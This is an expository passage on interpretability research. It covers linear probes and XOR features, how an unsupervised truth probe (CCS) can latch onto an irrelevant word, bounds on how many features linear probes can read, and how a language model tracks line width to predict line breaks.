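As with AND in random layers, a probe's success is poor evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers catalogued a great deal of readable information in networks between 2016 and 2019, and warns that its presence alone may not justify much of a conclusion. Changing the activations and observing the output is a better test of whether the model uses the information.

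XOR also gives a practical reason to vary a probe's training data. Someone who wants to detect false statements should include different topics, speakers and phrasings, even if none of these correlates with truth in the original data. No one can vary everything, so it still matters how much weaker the XOR directions are.

Probes trained without labels are at greater risk. The argument about XOR began with one such method, CCS, which looks for a direction that represents truth. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they end in "true" or "false". It subtracts the average vector for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the ending, and then trains the probe to give the two prompts opposite answers. The DeepMind researchers added "banana" to half the pairs and "shed" to the rest. The XOR of "banana" and "false" has opposite values within every pair, and the subtraction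 doesn't remove it. The probe sometimes learned this XOR and so sorted the questions by the irrelevant word instead of by truth.

### Storing features and reading them

Researchers who use probes usually assume some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some. Circular representations of weekdays are a counterexample to the strong version. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but finding one linear feature doesn't show that another is linear.

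The hypothesis also combines two claims that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates. Linear representation means that the activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the toy model of superposition. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector b whose inner product with x gives the feature's value to within a small error ε. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation. Linear accessibility matters to the model itself because a neuron in the next layer, like a probe, starts by taking a weighted sum.

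If a model stored only the features a and b, as an exact sum, the activations for their four combinations would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could recover their exclusive-or (XOR). Marks's probes did recover it, so either the model has a separate direction for XOR or for something correlated with it, or the activations are not exact sums of the basic features.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to represent m features if at most k are active at once. With a nonlinear decoder, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that could have produced the activations, which is much more than one layer of neurons can do. For linear probes, about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and the number needed grows almost that fast. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the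 number of dimensions needed with the nonlinear decoder and roughly quadruples it with linear probes.

The k² factor comes from interference between features. An inactive feature's probe picks up a little from each of the k active features, and in the worst case these errors all have the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/k. Random directions achieve this if the number of dimensions is proportional to log m divided by the square of the allowed overlap, which gives k²·log m/ε². The harder half of the proof shows that no other choice of directions does much better. With too few dimensions, some probe overlaps too much with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so the error is too large when those k features are all active.

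For a fixed number k of active features, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. At realistic sizes, however, the formula for random directions guarantees errors below ½ when reading a million features from 5,120 dimensions only if at most four are active. Typical inputs cause smaller errors than the worst case, so a real model can probably read features correctly with more than four active.

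Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the growth rate. Garg and colleagues prove this for yes/no features, where the probe only has to give a higher score when the feature is on. As with a single ReLU neuron on exclusive-or, this is because a threshold after the ReLU does no more than a threshold before it.

They also show that the vector that stores a feature can differ from the one that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The directions overlap, but the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. We would add (1, 0) to make the model's activations more cat-like, but use (1, −1) to find out whether a text mentions a cat. A drawing that shows only the stored directions can therefore make the interference look worse than it is.

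### Deciding whether the next word fits

In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and scanned documents, a language model has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model receives tokens without any character counts, but by the third line it usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

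In the main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42, so 8 are left. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters including its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, and the model predicts a line break.

The model has to keep track of the number of characters so far. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone who used only that probe might have concluded that the counts lie along a straight line. A curve is more practical because it can keep 150 counts distinct without very long vectors. A linear map can also rotate it.

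The model uses such a rotation to compute how much space is left on the line. The vector at each line break encodes the length of the preceding line on a similar curve. Some attention heads apply one linear map to this vector and another to the vector for the current count, then take the inner product. The maps align each count with a slightly larger width, so the inner product is largest when the line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but other heads respond most at other distances, so the sum of the heads' outputs differs between the two cases.

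Late in the model, about 90% of the way through its layers, the activations contain both the space left, i, and the length of the next word, j. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each value of i and each value of j from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages vary in nearly perpendicular directions and are only moderately curved. If we ignore the curvature, adding the vector for i to the vector for j puts each pair at the point (i, j) in a plane. The model should break the line when j is greater than i, so the line i = j separates the two classes:

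| Space left, i | Word length, j | j − i | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 2 | line break |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | the word |
| 10 | 8 | −2 | the word |

If both numbers used the same direction, the first and last pairs would merge, since both add up to 18. Opposite directions would work for this decision, because the sum would then be the difference between the two numbers, but the model could no longer recover either number on its own. With perpendicular directions, the model can recover both numbers, and a single neuron can still compare them.

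Other questions about the same pairs are not linearly separable. A neuron that responded only when a word fits exactly would have to respond to (8, 8) and (9, 9) but not to (8, 9) or (9, 8), which is the exclusive-or square again. Gurnee and colleagues found features that are active when the next word only just fits, and these make a line break less likely. Computing these features from i and j requires a nonlinearity.

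The arrangement was tested on real text by using the separating plane from the averages to predict where the line breaks should be. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from assuming that the model always predicts the next word correctly.

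Experiments that changed the model's activations or its input give stronger evidence that it uses these quantities:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the dimensions that hold the character count | Predictions get much worse only where a line break comes next |
| Replace the count in the example with another count | The prediction of a line break changes |
| Remove or replace the space left | The same two effects |
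| Insert "@@" into the text | Some counting heads attend to "@@", and the model no longer predicts the line break |

The last result is particularly convincing because the researchers predicted it from the mechanism. They had noticed that the counting heads attend to "@@" in files that list changes to computer code, where it can mark a place where a count should restart. They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that disrupted the line break most were largely those used in code. These experiments support the account of counting and of the space left. The evidence for the separating plane is less direct, since it rests on the averages and the AUC.

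The account also doesn't fully explain the decision. Gurnee and colleagues think words made of several tokens require more than the plane. They did not study how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible. The model doesn't seem to simply transfer the probability of every word that is too long to the line break.

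It is unclear how general the geometry is. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found such curves when the model could compute the quantity from the current token. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This is a little surprising, because counting the characters in a line also combines information from many tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the line-break test to open models and finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it performs.

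Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They needed an automatic search for features to find the right quantities, and then much manual work to describe the geometry. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had spent the past year shifting from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help with safety within 18 months.
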